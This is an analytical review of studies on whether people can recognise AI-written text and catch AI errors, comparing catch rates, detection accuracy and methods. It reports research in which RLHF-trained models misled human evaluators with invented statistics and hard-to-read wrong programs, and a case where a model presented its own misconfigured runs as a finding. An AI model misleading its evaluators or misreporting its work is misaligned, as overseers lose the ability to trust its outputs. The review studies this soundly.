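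Experience with AI writing can make people much better at recognising it. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) began with five readers. Four of them never used language models or didn't use them for writing, and they did little better than chance. The fifth edited AI text every day and was almost always right. Russell and colleagues then found four more people with similar habits, who also did well.

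These five frequent users judged 300 English articles of under 1,000 words, half of them written by AI, without any training or feedback. Their majority vote was wrong on one article. The AI articles came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, and some had been paraphrased or otherwise changed to hide their origin. The less experienced readers took any unusual word as a sign of AI, while the frequent users knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". The less experienced readers were nearly as confident, averaging 4.0 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.4 for the frequent users.

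The five readers' individual results varied widely, which the vote does not show. One reader recognised 87% of GPT-4o's articles, 17% of o1-pro's, and none of those that o1-pro wrote with instructions to sound human. Another recognised 90% of GPT-4o's articles and all of o1-pro's, with or without those instructions. A study with only one of these two readers would have reported either a collapse or an improvement on the same articles, depending on which reader it used.

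Experience with AI doesn't always help people recognise its writing. In the Turing tests, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use predicted a judge's accuracy. One possible reason is that editing AI prose teaches people its patterns, and a model that chats in slang shows few of them. However, the 33 AI experts whom Zhang and colleagues tested did better than other judges.

In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) tried to find the upper limit of human accuracy at recognising AI text. Their 19 readers, all researchers or students with experience of language models, judged nearly 8,800 examples in nine languages, each working in their native language. Accuracy averaged 87.6% and ranged from about 50% on Arabic tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles to 100% on Russian news. Most tests showed a human text beside an AI text, which makes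 the task easier than judging one text alone.

For Italian news, one reader recognised the AI text in 88% of the pairs with a small model, and in practically all of those with LLaMa-3.1-405B and GPT-4o. In the GPT-3 paper, by contrast, text from bigger models was harder to recognise. On Arabic tweets, GPT-4o's output was also harder to recognise than a smaller model's. The Italian and Arabic results each come from a single reader, so neither proves much about model size, but they show that whether bigger models are harder to recognise can change with the language and the kind of text.

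Ordinary readers can also learn to recognise AI text, provided they find out when they are wrong. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Half of the readers saw the right answer after each pair, and the others only at the end. Over the 17 pairs each reader judged, average accuracy was 65.1% with immediate feedback and 55.4% without it. The readers with immediate feedback became more accurate as they went on, although nobody told them what to look for.

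The readers without feedback were wrong most often when they were most confident, and their most confident answers were worse than chance. They seem to have assumed that the more readable text was the human one. Their odds of answering correctly were nearly eight times as high when this was true as when it was false. With feedback, the ratio fell to about three and a half, and the most confident answers were usually right.

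Knowing the supposed author also helps readers recognise an AI imitation. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which imitations of one person, built from ten years of private messages, were far more convincing to strangers than to acquaintances. In the paper's own test, 20 friends and colleagues of one of the researchers tried to tell that researcher from an AI imitation. Thirteen succeeded, but with so few attempts that could be chance.

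### A line through the scores

Readers without special training correctly judged whether AI wrote a text 58% of the time with GPT-2, 50% with GPT-3, between 71% and 75% with GPT-4, 55% with GPT-4o, and between 55% and 65% with GPT-5. The rise between GPT-3 and GPT-4 more likely came from a change in the tests than from people getting much better at recognising AI text, so these results may not show a trend across models. The readers of GPT-3's text saw one story, article or recipe at a time, while the readers of GPT-4's text saw it next to a human answer that was usually shorter.

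Comparisons within a single study are safer, so the table shows how much accuracy differed when one condition changed and most others stayed the same. The figures from Zhao and colleagues are approximate and assume an unbiased reader.

| What changed | Accuracy before and after | Study |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 58% to 50% | Clark and colleagues |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5, picking the AI answer | 75% to 65% | Zhao and colleagues |
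| GPT-4 to GPT-5, picking the human answer | 71% to 55% | Zhao and colleagues |
| No feedback to feedback | 55% to 65% | Milička and colleagues |
| No warning to a warning | 52% to 85% | a study in Ramos |
| Short prompt to persona, GPT-4.5 | 64% to 27% | Jones and Bergen |
| Inexperienced readers to frequent users, GPT-4o | 52% to 94% | Russell and colleagues |

A new model lowered accuracy at recognising AI authorship by 8 to 16 points. Feedback changed it by about as much, and a warning, a persona or a different kind of reader changed it by 30 points or more. Accuracy also varies with the kind of text. Wang and colleagues list an experiment by Chein and colleagues (2024) in which 203 people judged GPT-3.5's writing with 57% accuracy on news and 78% on social media comments. If later studies use more persona prompts or fewer experienced readers, measured accuracy will fall even if nobody's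 ability has changed.

Studies also differ in the proportion of their items that come from AI. Wellyanto and colleagues cite an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. Players identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when it was a bot, so a higher proportion of bots would have lowered the overall score.

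Untrained readers' unaided accuracy has declined on short texts from models run with particular prompts. The evidence is good for two steps, from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although in the second the human answers also came from a new group of people. The evidence of decline doesn't extend to every reader. The majority vote of the five frequent users was as accurate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as on GPT-4o, and missed only one of the 60 articles from o1-pro.

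## How well people catch AI errors as models change

Clark and colleagues reported that crowd workers could not recognise GPT-3's writing. Dou and colleagues later asked crowd workers what was wrong with a paragraph, rather than who had written it. They used this method, which they called Scarecrow, to compare errors across models of different sizes.

Each paragraph continued the first sentence of a news article from January 2020. GPT-3, Grover (a model trained on news) and two sizes of GPT-2 wrote some of the continuations, and the rest came from the original articles. The workers didn't know which were which. Before starting, they took a paid training course and had to score at least 90 out of 100 on a test. For each problem they found, they highlighted the shortest stretch of text that contained it, assigned it to one of ten types, rated how serious it was and explained it. Ten workers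 checked each paragraph. Dou and colleagues measured how much of the text workers had marked with each type of problem.

| Change as models got bigger | Types of problem |
|---|---|
| Fell | Wrong facts, breaches of common sense, incoherence |
| Stopped falling before GPT-3 | Straying from the opening sentence, bad arithmetic, grammar and usage |
| Rose with some bigger models, but lower in human text | Self-contradiction, repetition |
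| Highest in human text | Claims that need a search to check, technical jargon |

Self-contradiction rose partly because the smallest model's text was so often incoherent that it left little room for contradiction. Error counts also depended on the generation settings. When GPT-3 always chose the most likely next word, workers marked more errors in its text than in text from the larger GPT-2 model. Adding a penalty on repeated words reduced GPT-3's errors to about as few as workers marked in the human text.

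Scarecrow records only the errors that workers marked, so these figures are not catch rates, which would also require counting the errors nobody noticed. Fifty marks could come from 100 errors of which the workers caught half, or from 500 subtler ones of which they caught a tenth. When marks for wrong facts fall, the model may be making fewer factual mistakes, or it may be making mistakes that the workers don't recognise. Scarecrow defines a factual error as a claim that the worker knows to be wrong, so a false claim that sounds right to all ten workers goes unmarked. If they are unsure about it, they mark it as needing a search instead.

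Dou and colleagues used ten workers per paragraph because each one found only a low to moderate share of the problems, although most of what they marked was truly wrong. On average, a worker marked 35% of the text that the other nine had marked as repetition and 14% of what they had marked as bad arithmetic, but only 3% for wrong facts and 2% for breaches of common sense. These percentages aren't true catch rates, because the other nine can be wrong and two workers can give the same problem different labels. But they suggest that a lone reader notices some kinds of error far more easily than others.

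### Before and after training on human feedback

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, knew which outputs were wrong, so they could measure how often people caught the errors. They compared language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of training. In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and training adjusts the first model so that it produces outputs with high predicted ratings. Because people sometimes rate a convincing wrong answer as highly as a right one, a model could raise its score by becoming more convincing without becoming more accurate.

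In one task, the model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the other task, the model wrote a program to solve a given problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and they could write and run tests.

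For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments in this task, and the other on the preferences of chatbot users in general. For the programs, they used no reward model and rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. They chose this rule because the evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests.

Wen and colleagues report a "false positive rate", the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted. The catch rate is 100% minus that figure.

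| Set-up | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Catch rate, before and after | Share of all verdicts that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% to 65.1% | 59.0% to 34.9% | 42.9% to 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% to 70.2% | 53.3% to 29.8% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% to 47.9% | 70.4% to 52.1% | 31.3% to 45.7% |

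The evaluators always knew they were judging a model's output, but not whether it came from the model before or after training. Their catch rate still fell after the model's training, by 24.1 points in one question-answering set-up and by 18.3 points in programming. Error detection can therefore get much worse while people's knowledge of authorship stays the same.

Part of the fall could be response bias, because the evaluators accepted more outputs of every kind after the training. Their approval rate rose by 6 to 14 points while the models' accuracy hardly changed. But they also became less able to tell right answers from wrong ones. With the general reward, about half of the model's answers were right both before and after training, so the evaluators' overall error rates imply that the gap between the share of wrong answers they caught and the share of right answers they mistakenly rejected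 shrank from about 18 points to less than 4. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after the training, which is worse than chance.

The evaluators put in as much effort after the model's training as before it. They used the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions, and after the training they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests. The questions weren't harder either, since Wen and colleagues calculated how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

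Training changed how the models presented their wrong answers. Before training, the question-answering model might begin by defending answer A and end up defending answer B, which evaluators easily noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. In programming, the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of an evaluator's tests, and they were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. When Wen and colleagues instead trained a model on actual correctness, it misled people far less often.

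These were small models, with about seven billion parameters, and the time limits were tight. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in three minutes, so the evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. The people who originally determined the correct answers had no time limit. Reviewers with more time would presumably catch more errors, although we can't tell from this study how many more. The programming result depends on only ten evaluators, nine of whom made more mistakes after the models' training.

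Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found more serious problems in the code. The reward models for the question-answering task were not given the passage, so they couldn't reward answers for being correct. The model under training was given only the beginning of the passage, which in 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. Training therefore rewarded it mainly for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time. In the programming task, the training also truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

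Chandna and colleagues then corrected the set-up with the general reward. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they restored the cuts but kept the newer model, it learned almost nothing, though it didn't get worse as its reward rose. The original result therefore seems fragile even apart from the missing text. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information by design, since real evaluators can't read long documents either. That is true of many evaluators, but their paper doesn't mention the cuts and presents the training as standard.

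The criticism concerns how the misleading outputs were produced. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, and its catch rates are still a fair measure of how those evaluators did with those outputs. So the experiment is good evidence that people can catch fewer errors even when they know an AI wrote the output, but only weak evidence that ordinary training causes this from one model generation to the next. The corrected training produced a model that made far fewer errors, but nobody has tested whether its remaining errors are harder for people to catch.

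### Harder questions and fewer refusals

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from three families (GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM) developed over several years. They gave the models sums, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and practical tasks such as rearranging a schedule. They sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, which included refusals, excuses and text that didn't answer the question.

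Later GPT models gave more correct answers than earlier ones, but also more incorrect ones, because they avoided fewer questions. The early GPT-3 models often produced something that nobody could mistake for an answer. GPT-4 almost always answered, and its wrong answers were usually plausible. Reviewers can easily spot a refusal or a string of nonsense, so if later models replace these with plausible wrong answers, reviewers have more work to do even if their skill stays the same.

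In a separate study, Zhou and colleagues recruited people online, mostly non-experts, and asked them to judge whether a model's answer was correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. The researchers looked for a safe range of questions, easy enough that models seldom get them wrong and people seldom accept the errors that remain. They found one for easy sums and for a wider range of anagrams. People expect about half of their peers to fail to unscramble "ngiotuq", but anyone who sees the answer "quoting" can check it letter by letter. The researchers found hardly any safe range for the city questions, the science questions and the practical jobs.

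Participants also did not reject more answers as the questions got harder, even though the models made more errors. They could recognise a hard question but still often accepted a wrong answer to it.

Zhou and colleagues plot people's mistakes against the difficulty of the question, not the generation of the model. So although the study's title describes models as becoming less reliable and its data cover models from 2020 to 2023, the results don't show whether people catch fewer of GPT-4's errors than of GPT-3's. They do suggest an indirect way that people could miss more errors. If people trust a newer model with harder questions and don't check the harder answers more strictly, they will let more errors through, even if the model's generation doesn't affect how well they check.

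### Planted errors and hand-graded work in 2026

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports a more recent catch rate. The AI system it describes, also called EduPanel, is built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy, coverage and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the system's scores and reasons, and rated how far they agreed with each. The researchers had changed some of the system's scores by at least two points, but told participants only that the assistant could be wrong.

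The experts caught the planted errors 44% of the time and raised false alarms on 10% of the sound scores. That is a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1, roughly twice that of the lecturers who tried to recognise AI-written thesis excerpts, although the two tasks are too different for the comparison to mean much. The catch rate depended on the size of the error:

| Size of the planted error | Catch rate |
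|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

The experts missed 45% of four-point errors, which turn the best possible score into the worst or the reverse, even though they had already scored the same video themselves. They noticed undeserved praise (51%) more often than undeserved criticism (40%).

Dong and colleagues made the test easier in one respect by leaving out planted errors that an expert could not have verified from the video alone. A video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, contains the kind of error this rule excludes. Its narrator places the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. In their first round of scoring, all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. In another respect, the test was harder than checking a drug dose, because the experts agreed only moderately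 on the right scores. Some may therefore have honestly shared the view that the researchers had planted.

The 44% falls between the rates that Wen and colleagues found after training for questions (30% to 35%) and for programs (52%). These numbers can't establish a trend because the reviewers, tasks and time allowed all differ, and in the *EduPanel* study the researchers, not the model, created the errors. Measuring a change between model generations would require giving the same kind of reviewer the same kind of task with two models, as Zhao and colleagues did for authorship with GPT-4 and GPT-5.

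Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, has looked at errors the strongest models make by themselves. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that the group's own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The following month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of six models, including the successors to these two, met the employee standard.

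One flaw the graders found shows what a reviewer now has to look for. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Because the figure itself was correct, a reader can catch the wrong explanation only by asking whether the limit was high enough, and that takes some experience of running such experiments.

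Epoch's graders evidently have that experience, so specialists can still find serious flaws in the best models' work in their own field. But the grades don't show what share of the flaws the graders caught. Any flaw they missed raised the model's score, just as any error Scarecrow's workers missed lowered the count. A newer model's higher score could therefore come from better work or from flaws that are harder to see. Epoch did have some practical evidence of better work, since it dropped a basic chart-making task from the test once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Its staff now partly automate that step.

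In *candid thoughts on ReplicationBench*, a specialist who worked on that benchmark of AI agents' research work describes checking what the agents did. Reading their reasoning or code comments was often enough to find the most obvious departures from the instructions, because the models tended to disclose when they skipped a step or used a fallback answer. But by this account, the checker completely missed plenty of other errors. This is one person's impression, and nobody can count the errors they haven't noticed. It does suggest that catching some errors depends on the model disclosing them, which could change from one generation to the next without any change in the reviewer.

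### A lower catch rate from equally good readers

Better models seem to make fewer errors and also different kinds of errors. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes results on AA-Briefcase, a test made of long office projects with thousands of source files. It reports that the types of errors change as models improve, and that weaker models fail at basic execution. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that Claude Fable 5.2's remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

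A shift from obvious to subtle errors can lower the catch rate even if the readers don't change. Suppose an older model makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs and a newer model makes 20, with at most one error per output. Suppose also that readers catch 90% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones, whichever model made them.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Caught | Catch rate | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
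| Older model | 80 | 20 | 72 + 6 = 78 | 78% | 22 |
| Newer model | 4 | 16 | 3.6 + 4.8 = 8.4 | 42% | about 12 |

The catch rate falls from 78% to 42%, even though readers catch each kind of error at the same rate as before. They also miss fewer errors, because the newer model makes fewer. If they wrongly flag 10% of the sound outputs, 2.6% of the outputs they approve from the older model are flawed, compared with 1.3% from the newer one. Someone who acts only on approved outputs is therefore safer with the newer model, as long as its subtle errors do no more harm on average than the older model's errors.

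That advantage disappears if people use the newer model for about 1.9 times as many outputs. The readers would then miss 22 errors again, nearly all of them subtle.

False alarms could also lower the catch rate. With the older model, the readers flag 168 outputs, of which 78 contain errors. With the newer model, they flag about 106, of which 8 contain errors. A reviewer who is wrong about 12 times out of 13 might start to flag less, and would then catch a smaller share of each kind of error.

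An unchanged catch rate can be just as misleading. Suppose the newer model made 18 obvious errors and 2 subtle ones, and readers had become worse at catching both kinds, finding 85% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. They would still catch 15.7 of the 20 errors, or just over 78%, so the overall rate would not show the decline. A study can avoid both mistakes by reporting the catch rate separately for each kind of error.

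The example assumes that readers find some kinds of error much harder to catch, which good evidence supports. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on flawed chains of reasoning and found that they, like AI models, had the most trouble catching omissions. The share of omissions among a model's errors could therefore greatly affect its catch rate. Omissions already made up most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in medical advice.

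The example also assumes that models stop making obvious errors first, but the evidence for this is less clear. In Scarecrow, a single worker noticed repetition much more often than wrong facts. Yet workers marked fewer wrong facts as models grew, and more repetition with some of the larger models. It's unclear from the marks whether the models improved most on errors that are hard to notice, or whether their wrong facts became so plausible that even ten workers missed them.

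The number of missed errors falls in the example only because the newer model makes a fifth as many errors. Wen and colleagues' training made wrong outputs more convincing but hardly changed their number. In their question-answering task with the task-specific reward, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% after it, and the number of wrong answers did not fall to offset the increase.

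## Studies that put both questions to the same readers

The error detection rate in one study and the authorship detection score in another may differ because the studies used different readers, texts or time limits. A few studies avoid this by asking the same people both questions about the same texts.

### True and false tweets

In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) asked 697 people to judge whether tweets were accurate and whether a person or an AI had written them. The tweets covered 11 topics that attract false claims, including climate change, homeopathy for cancer and the flat Earth. For each topic, the researchers picked five true and five false tweets written by Twitter users, and five of each written by GPT-3 on request. The participants, who had responded to Facebook advertisements, each read one tweet per topic in October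 and November 2022, just before ChatGPT came out.

| Kind of tweet | Truth judged correctly | Origin judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| True, by a Twitter user | 72% | 67% |
| True, by GPT-3 | 84% | 34% |
| False, by a Twitter user | 92% | 60% |
| False, by GPT-3 | 89% | 40% |

The origin scores average 50%. They are higher for human tweets only because the participants leaned towards answering "human". The participants answered "AI" for 37% of GPT-3's tweets and 37% of the Twitter users' tweets, so their sensitivity to origin was zero.

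The readers were far better at judging truth than authorship. With human tweets, they caught 92% of the false ones and wrongly rejected 28% of the true ones, a d′ of about 2.0. With GPT-3's tweets, they caught 89% and wrongly rejected 16%, a d′ of about 2.2. So although they could not tell which tweets GPT-3 had written, they separated its true tweets from its false ones at least as well as they did with human tweets.

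The participants treated falsehood as a slight sign of AI authorship, answering "AI" for 40% of the false tweets and about 33% of the true ones, whoever had written them. This didn't help them identify AI tweets, because GPT-3 and the Twitter users had contributed equal numbers of false tweets.

The study also found that participants believed 11% of GPT-3's false tweets, compared with 8% of false tweets written by people. Spitale and colleagues suggest that GPT-3's text is easier to understand, and participants did judge its true tweets faster, in 21 seconds on average instead of 29. Clearer writing may have made participants more likely to believe GPT-3's tweets, whether they were true or false.

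Participants also rated how easy they found each task, from 1 (very difficult) to 5 (very easy), before and after the test. The average rose from 3.05 to 3.49 for recognising disinformation but fell from about 2.7 to 1.7 for recognising AI text. They gave the second rating before seeing their scores, so they seem to have noticed that they could recognise disinformation but not AI text. Spitale and colleagues interpret the fall as resignation, and worry that people who face a lot of confusing information will stop evaluating it critically. But the same participants became more confident about judging truth, so they don't seem to have given up on evaluating the content.

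The high truth scores depend on the kind of falsehood. Anyone who has heard that the Earth is round can reject a tweet that denies it. Two of the researchers classified every tweet and kept only those on which they agreed, which removed the debatable cases. They also left out GPT-3's failed attempts at disinformation, which it produced for only 80 of the 102 requests.

Invented details in a plausible news story are much harder to catch. Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025), in *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, took ten true articles about South Africa and had GPT-4o write a false version of each. In one false version, unnamed government insiders suggest that a police commissioner accused his minister out of a personal grudge. On a scale from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true), 89 readers gave the false versions an average of 3.38 and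 the true articles 3.26. The South Africans among them also rated the false versions slightly higher.

That result can't show whether the readers missed the invented facts or preferred GPT-4o's writing, because GPT-4o wrote every false article and journalists wrote every true one. To separate the two explanations, the study would have needed articles that GPT-4o had rewritten without changing the facts.

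Medical answers provide another case in which people did poorly on truth, although here different people answered each question. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, used answers by doctors on a health website and by GPT-3, and had physicians sort GPT-3's answers into high and low accuracy. About 100 members of the public guessed who had written the answers and were right about half the time. Another 100 or so judged whether the answers were valid. They rejected 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers, 5% of the high-accuracy ones and 19% of the doctors' answers. The difference between 13% and 5% corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.5. (An answer counted as low-accuracy if most of the physicians rated it "maybe" or worse, so some of those answers may not have deserved rejection.)

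Readers identified AI authorship at or near chance for both the tweets and the medical answers, but they caught about 90% of the false tweets and rejected only 13% of the doubtful medical answers. As the argument from probability distributions predicts, a chance score on authorship places almost no limit on the share of errors that readers catch.

### News on separate sliders

Loth, Kappes and Pahl asked readers both questions about news fragments on a website called JudgeGPT, with a separate slider for each question. They published two papers from this project in 2026. The April paper reported 2,318 judgements by 1,054 people, and *Interrupting the Chain*, published in August, reported 2,438 judgements by 504 people. Both papers cite the same archived dataset, so they are probably not independent tests.

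The August paper gives accuracy on both questions:

| | Origin judged correctly | Truth judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 58.4% | 68.1% |
| Legitimate news by AI | 44.6% | 65.8% |
| Fake news by AI | 58.6% | 75.1% |
| Judgements within 34 seconds | 47.8% | 67.3% |
| Slower judgements | 56.4% | 74.1% |
| First ten fragments | about 56% | 71.2% |
| Fragments 21 to 30 | about 56% | 60.9% |

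Readers judged truth better than origin in every row. Among the AI texts alone, they called 75.1% of the fake items and 34.2% of the legitimate ones fake, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. This is half the value for GPT-3's tweets but well above guessing.

The origin scores are harder to interpret, because about 98% of the fragments in the April paper came from AI. If the August data have the same mix, the origin score mostly reflects how often readers answered "machine". The April comparison with human writing also rests on only about 46 judgements, or 2% of 2,318.

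Some of the numbers are inconsistent. The overall origin score of 58.4% is higher than the scores for both fast and slow judgements, which is impossible if those two groups cover all the judgements. In the April paper, each participant reportedly rated between 5 and 87 fragments, but the totals give an average of only 2.2 per participant. The general pattern is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

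Readers' accuracy in judging whether the content was true fell by about ten points as they continued, while their accuracy in judging its origin stayed near 56%. The August paper suggests that judging content takes more effort than judging origin, so people tire of it sooner. If so, a reader could get worse at catching errors during a long session without any drop in their authorship score.

Origin detection may also have stayed flat simply because it had little room to fall. Readers started about 21 points above chance on truth but only 6 points above chance on origin. They lost roughly half of their advantage on truth. Losing half of their advantage on origin would have lowered that score by just 3 points, which would be hard to notice.

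The August paper calls the fatigue result exploratory because it pools answers by position in the session rather than following each person. With fewer than five judgements per person on average, at most about 100 of the 504 participants can have reached the 21st fragment, and those who stayed that long may have differed from those who left. The April paper describes a different pattern, in which accuracy improves over the first 15 to 20 fragments and declines only after about 30, as readers increasingly answer "fake". Answering "fake" more often would raise the share of fakes they catch but also make them suspect more genuine news.

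### Programmers and doctors

Experts can find it easier to recognise an answer's author than to judge whether the answer is correct. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), 12 people with programming experience, most of them students, compared a person's answer with ChatGPT's for questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. Participants rated how correct each answer was and guessed which one came from ChatGPT. They had 20 minutes and could run the code and search the web, but not Stack Overflow.

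Readers identified ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time, but recognised incorrect answers as incorrect only 61% of the time. The two percentages aren't directly comparable. Guessing would give 50% on authorship, because one answer in each pair came from ChatGPT, while the 61% is reported without the rate at which readers marked correct answers as incorrect. Even so, readers usually knew which answer was ChatGPT's and still missed about four in ten incorrect answers.

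In interviews after the test, ten of the 12 participants said they recognised ChatGPT partly by its language, such as how formal it was, and six mentioned its writing style. Seven said they had accepted wrong answers because the explanations were logical and the presentation was thorough and readable. The polished writing that helped participants identify ChatGPT thus also seems to have made its mistakes harder for them to notice.

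Five participants said they had recognised ChatGPT by mistakes they would not expect from a person. But ChatGPT also made plausible mistakes, which did not reveal its authorship.

In the drug-information study by Krichevsky and colleagues, the three evaluators were almost equally good at recognising ChatGPT's answers, so that skill can't explain why one of them flagged errors in 16 more of those answers than another did. Experience alone can't explain it either, since the doctor with four years of practice flagged fewer errors than the one with one year. The study had no independent list of the errors, so it can't show what share of them each evaluator caught.

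Studies of experts often lack a list of the errors in the texts. In Kaur and colleagues' experiment, described in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, 49 health professionals rated the accuracy of messages and guessed who wrote them. Their accuracy ratings for GPT-3.5 and for the doctors did not differ significantly. The messages might have been equally accurate, or the professionals might have overlooked errors in one set.

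*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) used more recent models but has the same gap. Four human reviewers judged 32 research proposals and correctly identified 79% of the AI proposals and 72% of the human ones, a d′ of about 1.4. The study also compares the quality scores that reviewers gave to AI and human proposals, but these scores are opinions of the proposals, not counts of the flaws that reviewers caught.

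Some researchers draw conclusions about error detection from authorship tests alone. In an authorship test in *The detectability paradox*, medical experts distinguished human reports from AI ones with about 60% accuracy. They weren't asked to look for mistakes in that test, but the paper concludes from the result that human verification becomes a less reliable safety control as the reports improve.

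### Whether the same people are good at both

Average scores don't show whether the people who recognise AI text well are also the ones who catch errors. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) approached this through the personality trait of intellectual humility, the awareness that one's knowledge is limited and one's beliefs may be wrong. They measured it in 99 Polish students with nine questions about health beliefs.

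Each student then read one dialogue in which a user asks an AI assistant about exercise and mental health. GPT-4 had written three versions, and 33 students read each. The first was scientifically accurate. The second contained unsupported claims, for example that exercise "detoxifies the brain". The third contained inventions, such as the claim that electromagnetic fields from muscles realign nerve pathways. On a seven-point scale, the average credibility ratings were 5.30, 3.73 and 3.36. The students found both pseudoscientific versions much less credible than the accurate one, but rated the mild version only slightly higher than the absurd one.

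Humbler students found the pseudoscience less credible. The correlation between humility and credibility was −0.39 for the mildly pseudoscientific dialogue and −0.46 for the strongly pseudoscientific one, but close to zero for the accurate dialogue. Humility didn't predict whether students recognised that an AI was involved. Students who recognised the AI found the dialogues about as credible as students who thought two people were talking, with average ratings of 4.11 and 4.18. Rządeczka and colleagues conclude that people judge content and source by independent processes.

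The study is too small to support that conclusion. In it, 61 students recognised the AI and 28 thought both speakers were human. With groups of that size and ratings this varied, the true difference in credibility could easily be 0.7 points in either direction, which is almost half the gap between the accurate dialogue and the mildly pseudoscientific one. A study of 99 people would also miss a true correlation of 0.2 about half the time, so a non-significant result is compatible with either no link or a modest one.

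The comparison of average credibility has another weakness, which a larger sample would not fix. Suppose the students who recognised the AI were also better at judging content. They would rate the accurate dialogue higher than other students did, and the pseudoscience lower. These differences could cancel out when averaged over the three versions. The comparison can therefore show whether one group is more trusting, but not whether it is better at separating good advice from bad. Since each student read only one dialogue, the study also can't measure how well any individual does this.

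The authorship question was also a limited test, because an AI had written all the dialogues. A student who always suspected AI would have been right every time. The 62% who answered correctly may have recognised GPT-4's writing, or noticed that one of the speakers was an AI assistant.

Other evidence suggests that the two abilities overlap. Wang and colleagues report that in an experiment by Chein and colleagues, the only trait strongly associated with recognising AI text was fluid intelligence, the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning. Empathy and social media use had no significant association. Fluid intelligence presumably also helps people notice faulty arguments, though the result concerns only authorship. Taking time may also help with both tasks. In the August JudgeGPT data, slower judgements were about 9 points more accurate on origin and 7 points on truth, but nobody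 assigned readers to go slowly, and careful readers may differ in other ways.

The two JudgeGPT papers differ on a third possible link, familiarity with fake news. In April, people who called themselves more familiar with it were more accurate on both questions, with correlations of 0.35 for origin and 0.29 for truth. In August, familiarity went with greater suspicion but had almost no relation to accuracy, with correlations below 0.12. Even with the April figures, the two abilities would be only weakly correlated if familiarity were all they shared, at 0.35 × 0.29, or about 0.10.

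A direct test would score each person on recognising AI authorship and on detecting errors, then correlate the two scores, but most of these experiments gave each reader too few texts for that. In the study by Spitale and colleagues, everyone judged 11 tweets. Somebody who only guesses will usually get between 3 and 8 of 11 right, so a high authorship score often reflects luck. And if nobody can recognise the author, as the average suggests, readers don't differ in that ability, so it can't correlate with anything. A better test would give each reader far more texts and use ones that some people can recognise as AI and others can't.

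For now, readers who are better at detecting AI authorship are probably also somewhat better at detecting AI errors, because intelligence and care should help with both tasks. That correlation, like one between spelling and arithmetic, would not show that the two abilities decline together when the model changes.

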